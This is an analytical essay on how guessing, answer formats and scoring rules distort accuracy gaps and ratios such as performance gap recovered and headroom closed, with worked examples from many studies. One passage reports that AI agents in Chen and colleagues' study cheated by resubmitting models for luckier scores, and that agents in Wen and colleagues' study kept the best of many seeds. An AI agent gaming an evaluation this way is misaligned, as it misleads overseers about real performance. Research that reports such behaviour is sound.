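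This comparison is itself confounded, because the benchmarks differ in who wrote the distractors and in the number of options, as well as in difficulty. *BenchMarker* classifies the ARC and MMLU items as student exam questions, and the SuperGPQA items as the joint work of experts and a language model.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* allows a narrower comparison within one test. About a fifth of its questions contain a word such as "except" or "not". The study's best system, which picks the option most similar to the question, scored 34.9% on these and 48.7% on the others. A baseline that ignores the question text scored 28.3% and 28.0%, so this shortcut worked about equally well on both groups, even though the system did much worse on the negated questions. But this is only one shortcut, and negated questions are a special kind of difficulty, because the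 correct answer to a question about what is *not* true may not be very similar to the question.

Guessing rates could be higher on easy items or on hard ones. A model probably knows more about the subject of an easy item, which would help it eliminate options and make the corrected gap too large. But if writers find it harder to invent plausible wrong answers to specialised questions, hard items may contain more clues, which would make the corrected gap too small (see the table of guessing rates). Without measurements, the direction of the error is unknown.

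### Guessing rates below chance

Refusals and unreadable answers lower the effective guessing rate. If a language model refuses or answers unreadably on a fraction *f* of the items it does not know, and guesses uniformly on the rest, the rate is (1 − f)c. With four options and an *f* of 40%, the rate is 15%, as in the last row of the table of guessing rates. The corrected gap is then 34 points instead of 30. If refusals occur only on hard items, the error is larger, because the corrected easy score stays at 80% while the corrected hard score falls to 43.3%.

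False beliefs can have the same effect. Frary discusses students who are convinced the correct option is wrong and guess among the others, so they have no chance of being right. A language model that has learned a common misconception may choose the same distractor every time.

Below-chance scores occur but are hard to interpret. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, calculate that uniform guessing would average 28% on their multiple-choice items, which have varying numbers of options. Mathstral, a small mathematics model, scored 21.9%. They did not count refusals, so the cause is unclear, but it may be bad luck. If the sample of 200 questions had the same mix of formats as the full collection, about 170 were multiple choice, and a six-point shortfall on that many questions is less than two standard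 errors.

### Free-response answers that are easy to guess

Free response has a chance baseline close to 0 only if there are many possible answers and none is very common. Suppose the answers to a set of counting problems are small whole numbers, and 20% of them are 2. A model that always writes "2" scores 20%. The score from always giving the most common answer is the free-response equivalent of the majority-class baseline, and researchers can calculate it from the answer key.

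The exams that Gabay and colleagues used include short-answer questions about, for example, how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. In data structures courses, such questions have a few standard answers, such as constant, logarithmic or linear time, so they can be guessed too. GPT-4o scored 46.7% on the short-answer questions and 56.7% on the multiple-choice ones, a difference that Gabay and colleagues attribute partly to guessing. Correcting the multiple-choice score with their 28% baseline reduces it to 40%, below the short-answer score. But nobody measured a baseline for the short-answer questions. If it were 20% (an invented figure), the corrected short-answer score would be 33%, and multiple choice would be ahead again.

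The evidence that models exploit this is weaker. The two small models in the study did so badly on the short-answer questions that Gabay and colleagues left their results out. Such low scores would be unlikely if the answers were easy to guess. The short-answer sample was also small, because people had to grade the responses by hand.

### Baselines that ignore the question

The simplest remedy is to replace 1/*m* with a baseline from the data. A majority-class baseline, such as the 53.9% for StrategyQA, accounts for an uneven answer key but no other clues. A question-blind baseline can account for more. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* uses one that picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. This works because 64.5% of the training questions share their answer with at least one other question. The baseline scored 28.1%, about three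 points above chance.

With 28.1% as the floor, the corrected score of the study's best system falls from 28% to 25%. But this floor may be too high for that system. When the study paired questions with the options of other questions, the system's accuracy fell to chance. If it had relied on common answers, it should have stayed above chance, because those answers were still among the options. A question-blind baseline shows that a shortcut exists, while the shuffled pairs test whether a particular model uses it. Neither can detect a model that reads the question, eliminates two options and guesses between the others.

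### Repeating items with altered options

Another approach is to ask each question several times with different options, since a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed every time. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation and Altered Answer Choices*, made 26 versions of each of 1,273 five-option medical questions. They shuffled the options, replaced distractors with "none of the above", or cut the list to two or three options. Their consistency-rebalanced accuracy (CoRA) then lowers the ordinary score according to how far it exceeds the share of questions that the model gets right in every version:

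CoRA = accuracy × (1 − (accuracy − share right in every version))

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right in every version | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 32% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% | 42% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% | 28% |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 have nearly equal ordinary accuracy, but BioMedical Llama3 is much more consistent. On ARC, the 10-point difference between Llama 3.1 and IBM's Granite grew to 40 points under CoRA, because Llama 3.1 answered every version correctly for only 7% of questions.

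Guessing still scores above 0 on CoRA. A uniform guesser is almost never right in every version of an item, so its expected CoRA is about (1/m)(1 − 1/m), where m is the number of options. This is 25% with two options, 19% with four and 16% with five, so CoRA would still favour easy items if they had fewer options.

Scoring by the share of items answered correctly in every version puts guessing close to 0, but it penalises small lapses heavily. A model that can answer a question but has an independent 2% chance of slipping on each version gets all 26 right only 59% of the time. The number of versions also grows with the number of options, from 20 for a four-option item to 56 for a ten-option one, so the same model would pass 67% of the four-option items and 32% of the ten-option ones. If the hard items had more options, they would look harder for this reason alone.

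Averaging over the versions has a different problem, because versions with fewer options are easier to answer correctly by guessing. BioMistral averaged 58% over all 26 versions but 43% over the ten that kept five options. Under the know-or-guess model, the difference in the chance baseline would account for about nine or ten points of the 15-point gap.

Repetition also doesn't correct for systematic clues to the answer. Cavalin and colleagues calculate that a uniform guesser would get all ten five-option versions right about once in ten million attempts, which assumes that each guess is independent. A model that recognises the correct option by its style can choose it in all ten versions.

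### Measuring the random floor

Researchers can measure a chance baseline, rather than assume one, by putting a random responder through the same test. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, does this for ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight games and tested them on 100 new levels. The usual measure of generalization is the score on training levels minus the score on new ones. Keshari also recorded the score of random play on both sets of levels, counting episodes the same way.

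The games have no answer options from which to set *c*, yet random play can do quite well. In a game called heist, where the player either completes a level or gets nothing, random play completed about 32% of the new levels. The trained agents completed about 29%, which was indistinguishable from random play.

After longer training with different settings, the agents completed about 69% of heist's training levels and 30% of the new ones, a gap of 39 points. Random play completed about 35% and 32%. Subtracting the random score from each result reduces the gap to about 36 points and shows that the agents were no better than random on new levels. The random score differed by about four points between two sets of levels from the same generator, so researchers need to measure it for both sets of items they compare.

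Keshari also found that the same trained agent can score above or below chance depending on how it chooses its actions. Its network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. On new levels of a game called miner, random play scored 1.17, while the trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Agents that always took the most probable action scored below random play in all six runs. Keshari suggests that this way of choosing may trap an agent in a failing sequence that random moves would eventually break. A score below chance therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing.

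Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. Keshari notes that repeating the single best action, or using an agent trained without seeing the screen, would set a stricter baseline. An established scale sets the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen to 0. On that scale, agents scored close to 0 on new levels in four of the eight games, although in two of those four they were clearly above random play.

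The same limit applies to multiple-choice tests. A program that picks options at random can reveal grading errors and give the right baseline for a mix of formats. But it never refuses, always produces a readable answer and cannot rule out an absurd distractor. To find the floor for a particular language model, researchers must also count its invalid answers and test it without the questions, separately for the easy and hard items.

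## Does guessing distort performance gap recovered and other ratios?

Guessing raises scores on a multiple-choice test, but it does not change performance gap recovered (PGR) or supervision gap recovered (SGR) if the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all guess equally well. Both ratios can still be misleading when a test mixes answer formats, when the models guess at different rates, or when the gap between the models is small compared with the noise in their scores. Numbers below without a source are invented.

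### Why a shared guessing rate cancels out

An affine change of scale multiplies every score by one positive constant, *a*, and adds another constant, *b*, as in the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit. Write *W* for the weak supervisor's score, *S* for the student's and *T* for the strong ceiling. After the change of scale, PGR is

((aS + b) − (aW + b)) / ((aT + b) − (aW + b)) = a(S − W) / a(T − W) = (S − W) / (T − W)

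Subtraction cancels *b* and division cancels *a*, which leaves the original PGR. SGR has the same form, with the unsupervised score as *W*, the easy-trained score as *S* and the hard-trained score as *T*, so the same proof applies.

In the know-or-guess model, guessing is a change of scale of this kind. Rearranging accuracy = k + (1 − k)c gives

accuracy = (1 − c)k + c

so *a* is 1 − *c* and *b* is *c*. Raw accuracies therefore give the same PGR as knowledge rates.

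Suppose the weak supervisor knows 30% of the answers, the student 50% and the strong ceiling 70%. In free response, PGR is 0.50. If all three guess at random on the items they don't know, their scores are 47.5%, 62.5% and 77.5% with four options, and 65%, 75% and 85% with two. The gaps shrink, but the student is still halfway between the other two, so PGR stays at 0.50.

The proof holds for any guessing rate that the three models share, not only 1/*m*. If clues in the options let all three models guess right half the time on four-option items, they score 65%, 75% and 85%. Correcting these scores with a baseline of 25% gives 53%, 67% and 80%, all overestimates of knowledge, but PGR is still 0.50. PGR therefore needs a weaker assumption than the correction for chance.

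Researchers also do not need to correct PGR for guessing when they compare easy yes/no items with hard free-response items, but they do need to correct raw accuracy. The proof does not cover scoring rules under which equal gains in knowledge produce unequal gains in score, as can happen with partial credit.

### Which other measures stay the same?

Headroom closed, the share of the distance to a perfect score that a model gains, does not change either. A model that knows every answer scores 100% in any format, so guessing shrinks the gain and the headroom by the same factor. If knowledge rises from *k₀* to *k₁*,

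headroom closed = (1 − c)(k₁ − k₀) / ((1 − c)(1 − k₀)) = (k₁ − k₀) / (1 − k₀)

In the know-or-guess model, guessing also leaves the ratio of two error rates in the same format unchanged. A model's error rate is (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*), where 1 − *k* is its error rate in free response. The factor 1 − *c* is the same for both error rates, so it cancels. Headroom closed equals 1 minus the ratio of the final error rate to the starting one, so guessing doesn't change it either.

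A ratio of accuracies does change, because guessing adds *c* to both scores and dividing them doesn't cancel it. A model that knows 40% of the hard items and 80% of the easy ones has a hard-to-easy ratio of 0.5 in free response. With four options the scores are 55% and 85%, a ratio of 0.65, and with two options they are 70% and 90%, a ratio of 0.78. The model therefore appears less affected by difficulty when there are fewer options.

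The table compares the measures. The training measures use the models that can answer 30%, 50% and 70% of the items without guessing. The easy/hard measures use the model that can answer 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard items without guessing.

| Measure | Free response | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR or SGR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Headroom closed (30% to 50%) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
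| Hard error rate / easy error rate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy gap | 40 points | 30 points | 20 points |
| Hard accuracy / easy accuracy | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gain / starting accuracy (30% to 50%) | 67% | 32% | 15% |

The ratio of error rates stays at 3 only if the easy and hard items share a format. If the easy items have two options and the hard ones are free response, the error rates are 10% and 60%, and the ratio is 6.

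Headroom closed and ratios of error rates are also accurate only if a perfect score is possible. Suppose 10% of the reference answers in a free-response test are wrong, and a model that answers those items correctly gets no marks for them. If the model goes from knowing 40% of the answers to knowing 70%, it has closed half of its headroom. But its score rises from 36% to 63%, so the measured figure is 27/64, or 42%. PGR is unchanged if the faulty items are no easier or harder than the rest, because all three of its scores are multiplied by 0.9.

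A similar problem arises when models predict numbers instead of choosing answers. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses weak-to-strong training mathematically in this setting, using PGR and an "outperforming ratio" that compares the student with a strong model trained directly on a small labelled set. The labels contain random noise, and if researchers measure squared error against such labels, the noise adds the same amount to every model's expected error. That amount cancels in PGR, which uses differences between errors, but it moves a ratio of two errors towards 1 unless researchers subtract it first.

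### How recent studies use headroom closed

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) uses headroom closed to compare types of task with different starting scores. A small language model writes programs that transform strings such as names and dates, then trains on its own successful programs. Strozzi asks whether this training helps most on the type of task where the model is weakest. Raw gains would favour that type, because a type that starts lower gains more points for the same effort.

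Dividing by the headroom may not remove this advantage completely, so Strozzi adds another type of task with a similarly low starting score as a control. Strozzi credits the training with a special effect on the weak type only if that type closes a larger share of its headroom than both the easy type and the control.

On Strozzi's easier set of tasks, the model initially solved about 47% in at least one of eight attempts. The first round of training added 6.4 points and the second added 2.3, or about 12% and 5% of the headroom left before each round. The smaller headroom therefore explains little of the slowdown in this run.

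Guessing hardly matters here, because a random program matched the visible examples of a task in only 5 of 1,000 trials. At least one of eight random programs would match about 4% of the time. But on four-option questions, a model that guessed afresh on each of eight attempts would be right at least once 90% of the time. The headroom-closed ratio would still be correct on average, but differences in knowledge could change scores only within the top 10 points of the scale.

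Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the same formula normalized gain in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They train a language model on 64 programming problems and test how well the learning transfers to tasks ranging from the same problems in another programming language to unrelated problems. A program has to pass a set of tests, so guessing adds little to the scores here too. The starting scores are all between 22% and 29%, so raw and normalized gains show much the same pattern.

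The formula is harder to interpret when a score falls. On the unrelated problems, adding a worked example to the prompt lowered the score from 22% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues report this as a normalized gain of −15.4%, although the model lost more than half of its original score. The reported loss is smaller because the formula divides the 12-point drop by the model's headroom (the 78 points it could still have gained) instead of by its original 22 points. When a model starts with a low score, its headroom is much larger than that score, so even a large relative loss looks modest.

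Chen and colleagues use headroom closed as the target for AI agents that search for training methods to reduce failures such as deception. They calculate it for each of three to five benchmarks and take the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 55% and the geometric mean is 32%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. The best methods closed from 26% of the headroom for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking (pursuing a proxy for what the user wants).

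Chen and colleagues calculate headroom closed before they combine the benchmarks, so differences in guessing rates between benchmarks do not affect how much each one counts. Guessing can still increase headroom closed when a model starts below chance. Suppose a sycophantic model scores 20% on a two-option test because it usually sides with the user. If training makes it choose at random, it scores 50% and closes 37.5% of the headroom without becoming more truthful. Chen and colleagues reject methods that significantly lower a model's scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. This would probably catch a model that had started guessing everywhere, but not one that guessed only on questions like those in the sycophancy test.

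### Pooling items with different formats

A single PGR for a test with several formats can differ from the PGR that the models' knowledge would give. For format *i*, let *nᵢ* be its share of the items, *cᵢ* its chance baseline and *dᵢ* the gap in knowledge between the strong ceiling and the weak supervisor. In raw accuracy the gap on that format is (1 − cᵢ)dᵢ, and the student recovers a fraction PGRᵢ of it. Adding up the formats in proportion to their share of the items gives

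pooled PGR = Σ nᵢ(1 − cᵢ)dᵢPGRᵢ / Σ nᵢ(1 − cᵢ)dᵢ

The pooled figure is a weighted average in which format i has the weight nᵢ(1 − cᵢ)dᵢ. A free-response item has twice the weight of a two-option item with the same gap in knowledge, because guessing halves the gap in accuracy on the two-option item.

Suppose half of the items have two options and half are free response, and the gap in knowledge is the same on both. The student has a PGR of 0.8 on the two-option items and 0.2 on the free-response items. Pooling the raw scores gives a PGR of (0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/3 = 0.40, while correcting each format for chance before pooling gives 0.50. If the two PGRs were swapped, the raw figure would be 0.60 and the corrected one would still be 0.50.

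This matters for an easy/hard split if answer format varies with difficulty. When the easy items have two options and the hard ones are free response, a raw pooled PGR mostly reflects performance on the hard items. A reader who takes it as an average over the whole test would underestimate a student that does well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

Pooling can also reverse the order of two training methods. Suppose method A recovers 80% of the gap on the two-option items and 20% on the free-response items, as in the example, and method B recovers 40% and 45%. Method B has the higher PGR on raw scores (0.43 against 0.40), but method A has the higher PGR after correction for guessing (0.50 against 0.43).

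Correcting for guessing removes the factor 1 − *cᵢ* from the weights but leaves *dᵢ*, so a format on which the strong ceiling barely beats the weak supervisor still counts for little, however many items it has. That is reasonable when a study measures how much of the total knowledge gap a student recovers, but a study of how well a method works on each format or difficulty level needs the separate figures.

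Pooled headroom closed has the same problem, because it weights each format *i* by nᵢ(1 − cᵢ)(1 − k₀ᵢ), where k₀ᵢ is the starting knowledge rate on that format. Wen and colleagues use two-way choices in all three of their test sets, so format doesn't affect the weights.

### When the models guess at different rates

The three models in PGR may not have the same effective guessing rate. A weak model may refuse or give unreadable answers more often than a strong one, and a strong model may be better at ruling out wrong options. The table uses the earlier models that know 30%, 50% and 70% of the answers to four-option items, so PGR in knowledge is always 0.50.

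| Effective guessing rate (weak, student, ceiling) | Scores (weak, student, ceiling) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25% | 47.5%, 62.5%, 77.5% | 0.50 |
| 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 38.8%, 56.3%, 73.8% | 0.50 |
| 12.5%, 25%, 25% | 38.8%, 62.5%, 77.5% | 0.61 |
| 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% | 38.8%, 56.3%, 77.5% | 0.45 |
| 25%, 50%, 50% | 47.5%, 75%, 85% | 0.73 |

If the weak supervisor gives no valid answer on half of the items it doesn't know, its guessing rate is 12.5%. When the student and the ceiling always answer, PGR rises to 0.61. The invalid answers lower the weak supervisor's score by 8.75 points, which adds 8.75 points to both the student's gain and the full gap:

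(15 + 8.75) / (30 + 8.75) = 0.61

Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a fraction between 0 and 1 moves it closer to 1. The effect is largest when the student has learned little. A student that can solve no more items than its supervisor without guessing, but always gives a valid answer, would have a PGR of 8.75/38.75, or 0.23.

The error can also go the other way. If the student learns from the supervisor to give invalid answers and the strong ceiling model does not, PGR falls to 0.45. If the student and the ceiling model can each rule out two wrong options and the supervisor cannot, PGR rises to 0.73. These same models would have a PGR of 0.50 in free response, so the 0.73 depends on the answer format.

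Correcting for chance does not help, because it rescales all three scores in the same way and so leaves PGR unchanged. Researchers have to count each model's invalid answers or prevent them. Hase and colleagues prevent them on their multiple-choice questions by comparing only the probabilities of the listed answers.

This problem can affect SGR because its baseline is a model given no training examples, which may not answer in the form the grader accepts. Suppose that, without guessing, the untrained model can answer 40% of a set of four-option items, the easy-trained model 50% and the hard-trained model 60%. SGR is then 0.50. If all three models guess at random on the remaining items, except that the untrained model gives invalid answers on half of them, the scores are 47.5%, 62.5% and 70%, and SGR rises to 0.67. The increase credits the easy examples with teaching the answer format, which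 examples of any difficulty could have taught. In free response, the untrained model can also lose credit on items it could answer if its answers are unreadable, and this raises SGR in the same way.

The number of options also affects the measure Burns and colleagues use to test whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes. They count how often the two models agree on items that the supervisor gets wrong. With two options, a student that is also wrong on such an item has to agree with its supervisor, whether it copied the answer or made its own mistake. With four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors. On their two-option language tasks, this is the same as finding that larger students are right more often where the supervisor is wrong.

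### Sampling noise in a ratio

Guessing cancels out of PGR on average, but random variation in how many guesses are correct does not. PGR divides by the gap between the strong ceiling and the weak supervisor. Guessing shrinks that gap and, when the models know few of the answers, usually makes the scores noisier too.

Suppose the weak supervisor knows 10% of a set of hard items and the strong ceiling knows 30%, and each model answers its own 500 items. In free response, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of 2.4 points, or about 8 standard errors. With two options, guessing raises the scores to 55% and 65%, so the gap is 10 points with a standard error of 3.1 points, or about 3 standard errors. Precision improves with the square root of the number of items, so the two-option test needs about six times as many items to measure the gap with the same relative precision.

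The standard error of PGR itself is approximately

√(SE(S)² + PGR² × SE(T)² + (1 − PGR)² × SE(W)²) / (T − W)

where SE(S), SE(T) and SE(W) are the standard errors of the three scores. The table gives the result for a student halfway between the other two models, with 500 items for each model.

| Share of answers known (weak, student, ceiling) | Free response | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
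| Hard items: 10%, 20%, 30% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Easy items: 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

In free response, PGR is about equally precise on easy and hard items. With two answer options, it is much less precise on the hard items. The 95% margin of error there is about ±0.5, so a true PGR of 0.5 could easily produce a measured value close to 0 or 1. With these samples, a measured PGR of 0.7 on the easy items and 0.3 on the hard ones would not be enough evidence that difficulty affected PGR.

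Researchers usually give all the models the same items. This makes the comparison more precise, because an item that happens to be easy raises every score, but it helps much less when the models guess. Suppose the strong ceiling knows everything the weak supervisor knows, and the models guess independently. Sharing the items then increases the free-response gap from 8 to 11 standard errors, but the two-option gap only from 3.2 to 3.4. To match the precision of the free-response test, the two-option test would need 11 times as many items, compared with six times as many when each model gets different items.

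When the gap is small compared with its standard error, PGR can take almost any value. Suppose each model answers only 100 two-option items, and the true scores are still 55%, 60% and 65%. The strong ceiling would score below the weak supervisor about 7% of the time. If the weak supervisor scored 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 59%, PGR would be 1/(−1) = −1, although the student did better than both.

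Less extreme errors are harder to notice. A weak supervisor score that is low by chance raises the student's PGR, because that score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the supervisor scored 52% instead of 55% and the other scores were exactly right, PGR would be 8/13, or 0.62.

Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial and the weak one did better than chance. Both conditions help keep the denominator of PGR away from zero. When they tried one of the resulting methods on a larger production model, they reported an improvement of 0.5 points, which they judged to be within the noise. A ratio could have hidden how small the improvement was, since half a point is a PGR of 0.05 if the gap is 10 points and 0.50 if the gap is 1 point.

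The supply of hard items limits how far a study can reduce noise. Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level MMLU questions and limited training sets to 160 questions in most experiments, partly to leave enough for testing. If all 160 come from the college-level questions, 443 remain, and a score near 50% on that many items has a standard error of 2.4 points. If training on hard items added 5 points, the denominator of SGR would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, assuming the two scores were independent. Using the same items for both scores would reduce that standard error. Hase and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random choices of training data and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the results.

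Choosing the best of many noisy scores also biases the result upward. Chen and colleagues note that this affects the figure they report for each failure, which is the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best measured score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true score. Some agents exploited this deliberately. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, 26 were resubmissions of the same model to get a luckier score. Wen and colleagues also saw their agents try many random seeds and keep the best one.

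The answer format affects the bias because it affects the noise. For example, ten equally good methods might each have a true PGR of 0.50 on the hard items and be tested on separate sets of 500 items. Even if the weak supervisor's score and the strong ceiling were known exactly, the highest measured PGR of the ten would average about 0.64 in free response and 0.84 with two options.

### Averaging ratios from several tests

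Researchers with results from several tests can average the PGRs, or average the scores first and calculate one PGR from the averages. The two methods can give very different answers.

| | Gap between weak supervisor and ceiling | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 20 points | 10 points | 0.50 |
| Test 2 | 2 points | 3 points | 1.50 |
| Mean of the two PGRs | | | 1.00 |
| PGR from the average scores | 11 points | 6.5 points | 0.59 |

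If the student had scored 2 points lower on test 2, its gain there would have been 1 point, and both methods would have given 0.50. That 2-point change moves the mean of the ratios by 0.50 but the ratio of the means by only 0.09. The ratio of the means is steadier because it weights each test by the size of its gap.

Zhang and colleagues average normalized gains, but dividing total gain by total headroom gives nearly the same result in their data. For their most heavily trained reinforcement-learning model, the mean normalized gain on the two problem types closest to the training problems is 46%, compared with about 47% using totals, because the headroom is nearly the same for both types.

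A shared guessing rate cancels within each test, so it does not affect the mean of the PGRs. But it makes the ratio of the means give less weight to tests with few options, as in the pooling formula. Correcting each test for chance before averaging the scores removes this weighting and keeps small gaps from dominating the result.

Burns and colleagues take the median PGR over their 22 language tasks, which limits the influence of a few tasks with tiny gaps. They also report median accuracies, but readers cannot calculate the median PGR from these, because the medians for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling may come from different tasks.

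Another way to deal with small gaps is to give up the ratio. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, study models that judge whether two passages have the same author. They feed a model a passage by the wrong author, replace the output of one layer with the values from a passage by the right author, and measure how much of the right author's score returns. The usual measure has the same form as PGR:

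recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

"Clean" is the score for the right author's passage, "corrupt" the score for the wrong author's, and "patched" the score after the replacement. Kulumba and colleagues point out that one type of model gives the two passages very similar scores, so a tiny change can produce an enormous percentage. In their main results, they instead count how often the model still ranks the right author's passage above the wrong one. This measure is bounded, but it has a chance baseline of 0.5 and does not record the size of the gap between the two passages' scores.

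## How do exact match, partial credit and penalties change gaps and ratios?

Exact match makes items with long answers look harder than items with short ones, even if a language model handles each part of the answer equally well. Exact match also changes performance gap recovered (PGR), which a shared guessing rate does not. Partial credit and penalties for wrong answers can distort both the gap and PGR, and automatic checkers add further errors when they fail to recognise a correct answer. Numbers without a source are again invented.

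### Answers with several parts

Suppose an answer has *L* parts, and a model gets each part right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Exact match gives the mark only if every part is right, so the expected score is

exact-match score = q^L

If a model has a probability *q* = 0.9 of getting each part right, independently of the others, then under exact match it scores 0.9² = 81% on two-part items and 0.9⁸ = 43% on eight-part items. If the easy items have two parts and the hard items have eight, the accuracy gap is 38 points, although the model is equally good at each part. With partial credit for each part, it would score 90% on both groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used similar arithmetic in 2023 to argue that all-or-nothing metrics create some of the apparent jumps in ability as models grow.

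The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often cluster. A model might get every part right on 80% of items and half the parts right on the rest. It would still be right on 90% of parts, but its exact-match score would be 80% whether the items had two parts or eight. If errors cluster to some degree, the gap in the example lies between 0 and 38 points.

Tests are often meant to measure whether a model can get every part right. A program with eight functions is no use if one of them crashes, and a list of a patient's drug allergies is dangerous if it leaves one out. For such tasks, 43% correctly estimates how often the model does the whole job, and the length of the answer is a real source of difficulty. But the fall from 81% to 43% is not evidence that the model reasons less well about each part of a hard item.

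### What exact match does to PGR

Raising every score to a power is not an affine change of scale, so it can change PGR. In the table, the weak supervisor gets 60% of parts right, the student 80% and the strong ceiling 90%.

| Scoring | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, any number of parts | 60% | 80% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Exact match, 2 parts | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.62 |
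| Exact match, 5 parts | 7.8% | 32.8% | 59.0% | 0.49 |
| Exact match, 10 parts | 0.6% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 0.30 |

Exact match shrinks differences between low success rates and widens differences between high ones. With ten parts, the 20 points the student gained over its supervisor become 10, while the 10 points it still lacks become 24. If errors are independent and the student scores strictly between the other two, PGR is lower under exact match than under partial credit. Supervision gap recovered (SGR) falls in the same way, and headroom closed falls even faster. An improvement from 60% to 80% of parts correct closes half of the headroom under partial credit, 27% under exact match with five parts, and 10% with ten.

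This matters when a study reports PGR separately for easy and hard items. If the easy items had two parts and the hard ones ten, PGR would fall from 0.62 to 0.30, and a reader might conclude that weak supervision works about half as well on hard problems. Correcting for chance would barely reduce the drop, because almost none of it comes from guessing.

### When partial credit only changes the scale

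Partial credit is harmless to PGR if wrong answers earn the same average credit whichever model gives them. Let *p* be the share of answers that are completely right and *r* the average credit for the others. Then

partial-credit score = p + (1 − p)r

This is the know-or-guess equation with *r* in place of the chance baseline. If a grader gives a quarter of a mark to every wrong answer that includes some working, and every model shows its working, *r* is 0.25 for all of them. PGR then stays the same as under exact match, and the accuracy gap shrinks by a quarter.

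On items with several parts, *r* usually depends on the model. In the five-part example, the weak supervisor's answers with at least one error earn 57% of the marks on average, the student's 70% and the strong ceiling's 76%. A stronger model's wrong answers are closer to being right, so partial credit changes the relative sizes of the gaps between the models, not just their overall scale.

Exact match and partial credit can also rank two models differently. Suppose each item has four parts. Model A has an independent 80% chance of getting each part right, while model B gets all four parts right on 70% of items and none right on the rest. With partial credit, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. With exact match, B still scores 70%, but A drops to 41% (0.8⁴).

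An accuracy gap can change even if *r* is the same for every model, because *r* may differ between easy and hard items. Suppose a model gets 60% of the items in each group completely right. If its other answers earn half marks on the easy items and nothing on the hard ones, it scores 80% and 60%, a 20-point gap that comes entirely from the marking scheme.

### Knights-and-knaves puzzles

Knights-and-knaves puzzles are a common test of logical reasoning, and their answers grow longer as the puzzles get harder. Each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. In one three-person puzzle, Henry says that Samuel is not a knight, Alexander says that Henry is a knave, and Samuel says that if Alexander is a knave then Henry is a knight. The only consistent answer is that Henry is a knave and the other two are knights.

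That puzzle comes from *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), which uses a dataset introduced in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). The 2026 paper defines a puzzle's difficulty as its number of people, *n*. There are 2ⁿ possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ under exact match. If the grader instead gives credit for each person, a blind guess earns half the marks on average, however many people there are.

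| People | Blind guess, exact match | Blind guess, credit per person | 95% right per person, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 86% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 50% | 74% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 60% |

Credit per person removes the effect of length but brings back a high chance baseline. Suppose a model solves 80% of three-person puzzles and 50% of ten-person puzzles, and guesses blindly on the rest. Exact match gives a gap of about 32 points, close to the true gap of 30, while credit per person gives scores of 90% and 75%, a gap of only 15. Exact match is therefore better for a model that either solves a puzzle or guesses blindly. If a model instead makes occasional independent slips, credit per person better shows whether its reasoning about each person has got worse.

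Mordig and colleagues asked whether curriculum learning, which orders training problems from easy to hard, helps models learn deductive reasoning. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on puzzles with three to six people, then tested them on puzzles with three to ten. During training, a correct answer in the required format earns 3 points, and a wrong answer that mentions everybody earns −0.5, whether it gets one person's role wrong or everyone's. The study's accuracy figures also count an answer as correct only if every role is right.

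The study found no consistent benefit from an easy-to-hard order over a random one. Exact match could hide a benefit on the largest puzzles. If one method raised the share of correctly identified people from 60% to 70%, with independent errors, the share of ten-person puzzles solved would rise from 0.6% to 2.8%. With the study's 128 test puzzles at each difficulty, the number solved would rise from about one to about four. But the study also found no consistent benefit on arithmetic word problems whose answer is a single whole number, so the scoring of multi-part answers is unlikely to explain the result.

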